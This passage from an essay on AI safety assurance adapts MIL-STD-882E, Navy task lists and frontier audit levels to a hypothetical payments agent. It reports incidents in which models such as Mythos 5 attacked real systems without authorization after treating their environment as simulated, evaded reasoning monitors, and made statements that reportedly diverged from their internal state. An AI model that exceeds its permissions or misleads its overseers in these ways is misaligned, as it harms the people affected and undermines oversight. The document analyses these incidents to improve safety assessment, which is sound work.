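*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) is another attempt to adapt system safety to AI. It describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early code-writing model. Because hazards from such models were poorly understood, the assessors first tested what Codex could do, then used the results to judge the probability and severity of each hazard. Codex lost track when a task involved four or more interdependent variables, and it never produced correct code for tasks that required programs to run at the same time and coordinate. These 2022 results no longer describe the best models. An assessment that starts from capabilities goes out of date when those capabilities change, whereas the payments company's severity rating would still apply if the model changed.

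Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the lead researcher on that framework, went further in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), which she wrote in March 2023 and which appeared on a public research archive in 2026. She recommends MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk frameworks. She rejects the methods that engineers use for hardware parts, arguing that AI failures are systematic. She also warns that a model that does what its makers intend is not necessarily safe, since the intention itself can cause harm.

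Her main addition is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a dry motorway may not be safe in a snowy city, and aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each use of a general-purpose model, covering the application, the people involved, the ways in and out of the system, and what it could damage. For the payments agent, the assessment would cover the release of payment code at this company with these tools, and would exclude unrelated uses of the model such as writing poetry.

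Khlaaf keeps MIL-STD-882E's ordinary matrix of severity and frequency but treats estimating likelihood as outside the scope of her paper. Her template also has no field for how much control the software has. The standard's software method exists because likelihood is so hard to estimate for software, and it would fill this gap. Her severity table, which comes from the Codex work, replaces the dollar limits with phrases such as "significant system or asset loss", so the payments company must decide for itself whether $10 million is significant.

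The US Navy has a list of tasks that Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center, developed in a two-year project funded by its office for weapons safety. His team built a mock system in which two robots delivered packages along routes chosen by AI, and worked out what evidence each stage of development would need. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) considers training data the weakest point because no official guidance covered how much data was enough or how good it had to be.

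Nagy's slides set out 14 tasks over five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding, and testing. Level 1 uses all the tasks. Level 2 skips the coding stage, level 3 also skips algorithm design, level 4 keeps only requirements and testing, and level 5 needs only the first four tasks. (The labels are confusing because level 1 is "highly confident" and level 2 is "most confident".) In the first four tasks, developers establish whether a function is AI, justify using AI instead of ordinary code, justify its degree of autonomy, and work through questions about the training data. If developers already know every input and the right answer to each, Nagy tells them to write ordinary code. The payments company could ask whether ordinary code would be enough for each thing it wants the agent to do. For example, it may need a language model to write a change but can use a short fixed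 program to release it.

Many of the other tasks suit systems that sort inputs into known classes. One requires a table of how often the system confuses each class with another, and another requires tables of how often each important feature appears in the training data. The payments agent has no fixed list of classes, and its developer can't identify which features of billions of documents led it to learn to release software. Nagy also sets deliberate attacks aside as a matter of confidence in the model rather than system safety. That distinction doesn't work for an agent that reads messages from strangers, since any message might contain an attacker's instructions.

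### Finding counterparts for the four analyses

The military standard's four analyses and in-depth testing all have possible counterparts for an AI agent, but the counterparts vary widely in quality.

For a frontier AI system, the requirements specify the agent's behavior. "Release changes that pass the tests" describes the job, and safety requirements limit how the agent may do it. For example, the agent must never change who can receive a payment without an engineer's approval, must touch only the systems on a given list, and must stop and report if the task seems to need anything else. Anthropic's incidents show the value of writing these limits down. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack, and when the researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An analyst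 can check such a specification for gaps and contradictions, as for any other program, but this does not establish whether the agent will follow it.

Architecture analysis applies to AI agents almost unchanged, since an agent's permissions, passwords, network connections and monitors are ordinary engineering. The standard ranks safety measures from most to least effective: remove the hazard, alter the design, add engineered safeguards, add warnings, and rely on signs, procedures and training. Removing an agent's network connection belongs at the top of that ranking, while a prompt telling it to stay off the internet belongs at the bottom. An architecture review would also examine what each monitor depends on. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.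 Such monitors have little independence because they rely on the output of the model they are supposed to check. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

Design analysis has no adequate counterpart. In ordinary software, the design shows what the program will do. Khlaaf points out that a model's design settles "how it learns, but not what it will learn", so the nearest equivalent is a study of the training data and process. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to find out why Mythos 5's reasoning was so biased, and found no definitive cause. The bias did appear in records of reinforcement learning, but its rate did not rise as training went on. Adding exercises designed to teach good conduct lowered the rate on a separate test. So a developer can document how it trained a model, and can sometimes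 show that a change in training made a behavior rarer, but it can't yet predict from the training what the agent will do on a payments system at night.

Code analysis is even harder to apply to a frontier model. A military analyst works backward through the code from each critical decision, but a model's decisions come from billions of numbers, not readable lines of code. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. When Anthropic applied its interpretability methods to the Mythos 5 incident, they "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence. That evidence would be too weak to satisfy a reviewer of brake software. Khlaaf concluded in 2023 that static analysis, formal proof and comprehensive testing did not transfer to these models, and the 2026 results give little reason to revise that conclusion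 for the model itself.

A method that Anthropic calls resampling is a partial substitute. Researchers restart the model from a chosen point in a transcript, change one piece of evidence, and see whether its action changes. This resembles the strictest coverage rule for ordinary code, under which testers must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Whether the target is real should be such a condition, but clearer signs of a real environment did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous, although they made it more willing to admit possible harm. Resampling can expose a missing check of this kind, but only for conditions that researchers think to vary, and it produces a frequency rather than a proof.

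That leaves testing, but the Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that it is hard to generalize from particular tests because models are sensitive to small changes in input, their workings are complex and opaque, and developers change them quickly. Anthropic's tests before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

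When tested in the right situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30%. Even at a 30% rate, ten runs have a 97% chance of showing the behavior at least once, so the original tests missed it because they lacked the right situation, not because there were too few runs. The newer figures are hard to interpret because the models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

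### A draft list of tasks

A list for the payments agent that follows the standard's pattern might look like this. Each task applies at the indexes shown, and the last column is a judgment about the state of the methods in late 2026.

| Task | Indexes | Who does it | Can anyone finish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reach real systems from any environment described as sealed | 1 to 5 | Whoever runs it | Yes |
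| Test the agent against each safety requirement in the company's own set-up | 1 to 4 | Payments company | Yes |
| Specify what the agent may touch and when it must stop | 1 to 3 | Both companies | Yes |
| Map every route from the agent to other systems, and show that each monitor works without the agent's cooperation | 1 to 3 | Payments company | Yes |
| Test impossible tasks, conflicting evidence and hidden instructions | 1 to 3 | Both companies | In part |
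| Document training, and measure dangerous behaviors before and after each stage | 1 and 2 | AI developer | In part |
| Trace each dangerous behavior found in testing to its cause in training | 1 and 2 | AI developer | No |
| Rerun critical decisions with each piece of evidence changed in turn | 1 | AI developer | In part |
| Explain critical decisions from the model's internal workings | 1 | AI developer | No |

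Two companies have to do this work because neither has all the evidence. The AI developer knows how it trained the model, but only its customer, a payments company, knows that the model has a bank connection. In a military program, the contract would pass such requirements from one company to the next. For commercial AI, a regulator would have to require the developer to supply its part, perhaps once per model instead of once per customer.

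The list also needs rules for when to repeat the work. Kapusta and colleagues want a plan, written at the outset, for maintaining assurance after release, since the system or its surroundings may change. For the payments agent, a new model version, tool or password should each reopen the tasks it affects. Changing the model reopens nearly everything except the severity rating.

### Recording evidence that nobody can supply

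Under the Table VI rule, a program records unfinished work as a risk. An equivalent rule for AI has to cover tasks that nobody knows how to finish. It should count these tasks as missing and not let developers mark them "not applicable", because otherwise a model would look better documented the less people understood it.

Under that rule, the first three versions of the payments agent always carry a recorded risk, because nobody can trace their behavior to training. The agent that only comments on code has index 3 and can have a nearly clean record. A company can still use an agent with a recorded risk if someone with enough authority signs for it, and can lower the risk level by adding independent safeguards or removing permissions. Companies that want to release code through an agent would still object that the rule counts against a useful practice that may be working well.

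The military rule gives no credit for finishing only some of the tasks, and copying this would be a mistake. If an agent at index 1 gets a High rating whatever its developer does, the developer has less reason to do the tasks it can. A better rule would bar an agent from use if its developer skipped a feasible task, and would let an official accept an unfinished task only if it was infeasible for everyone. The regulator, not the developer, would keep the list of infeasible tasks and shorten it as methods improved.

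The person who accepts the risk should not be in charge of the product's revenue. The payments company's customers have no equivalent of the military's user representative, so a financial regulator might have to act for them. Acceptance should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the model or its permissions change.

### Who examines the evidence

The task list determines what evidence must exist, but a regulator also has to know whether to believe it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies.

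| Level | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Length and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through ordinary access and some private information | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems in more depth, samples of training records, safety cases, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in whatever they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Months, $1 million or more |
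| AAL-3, high | All models with full access to their internals, and any decision or process, with constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several years, several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Continuous, several million dollars a year |

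Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

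These levels grade confidence in the audit, not the hazard. If an auditor gave the canteen agent an AAL-3 audit and the payments agent an AAL-1 audit, the payments agent would still be the more dangerous of the two. An AAL-3 audit could also establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The software criticality index and the audit level therefore work best together. The index sets how much evidence the companies must produce, and a rule could then set the minimum audit level for each index value.

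For index 1 and 2, the audit should be at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept a company's statements, and Anthropic would have told them in good faith that its tests had no internet access. Sampling at AAL-2 might not have helped either. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to break-ins, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. An auditor who tried the network connection would have found the fault at once. Auditors should first test the assumptions that the control rating depends on.

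Anthropic has agreed to let METR, the independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. This deeper access has some features of AAL-2, but the investigation does not cover the company's practices as a whole.

### Who may change the list

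Changes to the military task table need approval from the program's safety working group as well as from the buyer and the contractor. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also want developers and testers to point out tasks that provide little benefit for their cost. A frontier model's developer is in effect both contractor and buyer, since it decides what to build and whether the result is good enough, so left to itself it would approve its own exemptions.

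Developers should still propose changes, because they know which tasks are useless and the methods change every few months. An outside body should approve the changes and publish its reasons. Customers such as the payments company could add tasks but not remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US body that oversees accountants. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also keep the list of infeasible tasks.

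A list of evidence requirements can turn into paperwork even with outside approval. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits that become a "checkbox exercise", and several of the Navy's tasks carry that risk. They require developers to discuss a subject and document the discussion, which a team can do without measuring anything and still produce a file that looks complete. The joint-services guidance includes a useful test, which is that developers must be able to answer the question "Where is the evidence?"

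One way to hold developers to that is to fix in advance, for each task, the result that would count as failure. A developer could answer "Review the agent's handling of payment permissions" with a memo, whereas "Run 3,000 varied attempts to make the agent add a payee without approval, and withhold release if it succeeds once" produces a result that someone else can check. If no attempt succeeds, the test would also support, at 95% confidence, a success rate below one in 1,000 for attempts of that kind. The auditors should choose some of the attempts and keep them secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Where a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, so that missing access counts against the company as missing tasks do under the Table VI rule.

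### When every system lands in the top class

A frontier model can write software for hospitals, banks and power companies, where one death or a $10 million loss is enough for the catastrophic category. Nearly any version with real permissions will therefore rate as catastrophic, and it will get index 1 if it has one safeguard or none. If every system is in the top class, a regulator can no longer use the index to decide where to look first, and a small number of qualified assessors must divide their time between thousands of payments agents and the few systems that could kill a million people.

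Khlaaf's advice to rate each use separately removes some of the crowding. The canteen agent needs much less attention than the payments agent, though both run on the same model. Separate ratings work only while each agent stays within its assigned use, and the models in the 2026 incidents did not. If an agent is skilled at breaking into other systems, analysts may have to rate severity by what it could reach as well as what the company has given it access to. The canteen agent would then move up to category 1 unless something other than its own behavior confined it to its task.

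The severity scale also needs a category above the military's four, for harm that OpenAI calls severe, such as thousands of deaths. A regulator could add one and leave the others in place. The payments agent would stay in the catastrophic category, where its companies could do the feasible tasks and ask an official to accept the risk of leaving the rest undone. A model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon would go in the new category, where the audit would be deeper and officials could not accept the risk of missing evidence.

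Some systems will still correctly be rated in the top class whatever their permissions. If a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, anyone can run it with any tools they like and no monitor. The developer can't lower the model's control category by restricting permissions or adding independent checks, and can't withdraw the model if a later test finds a problem. The evidence must therefore be complete before release, including the parts that nobody yet knows how to produce.
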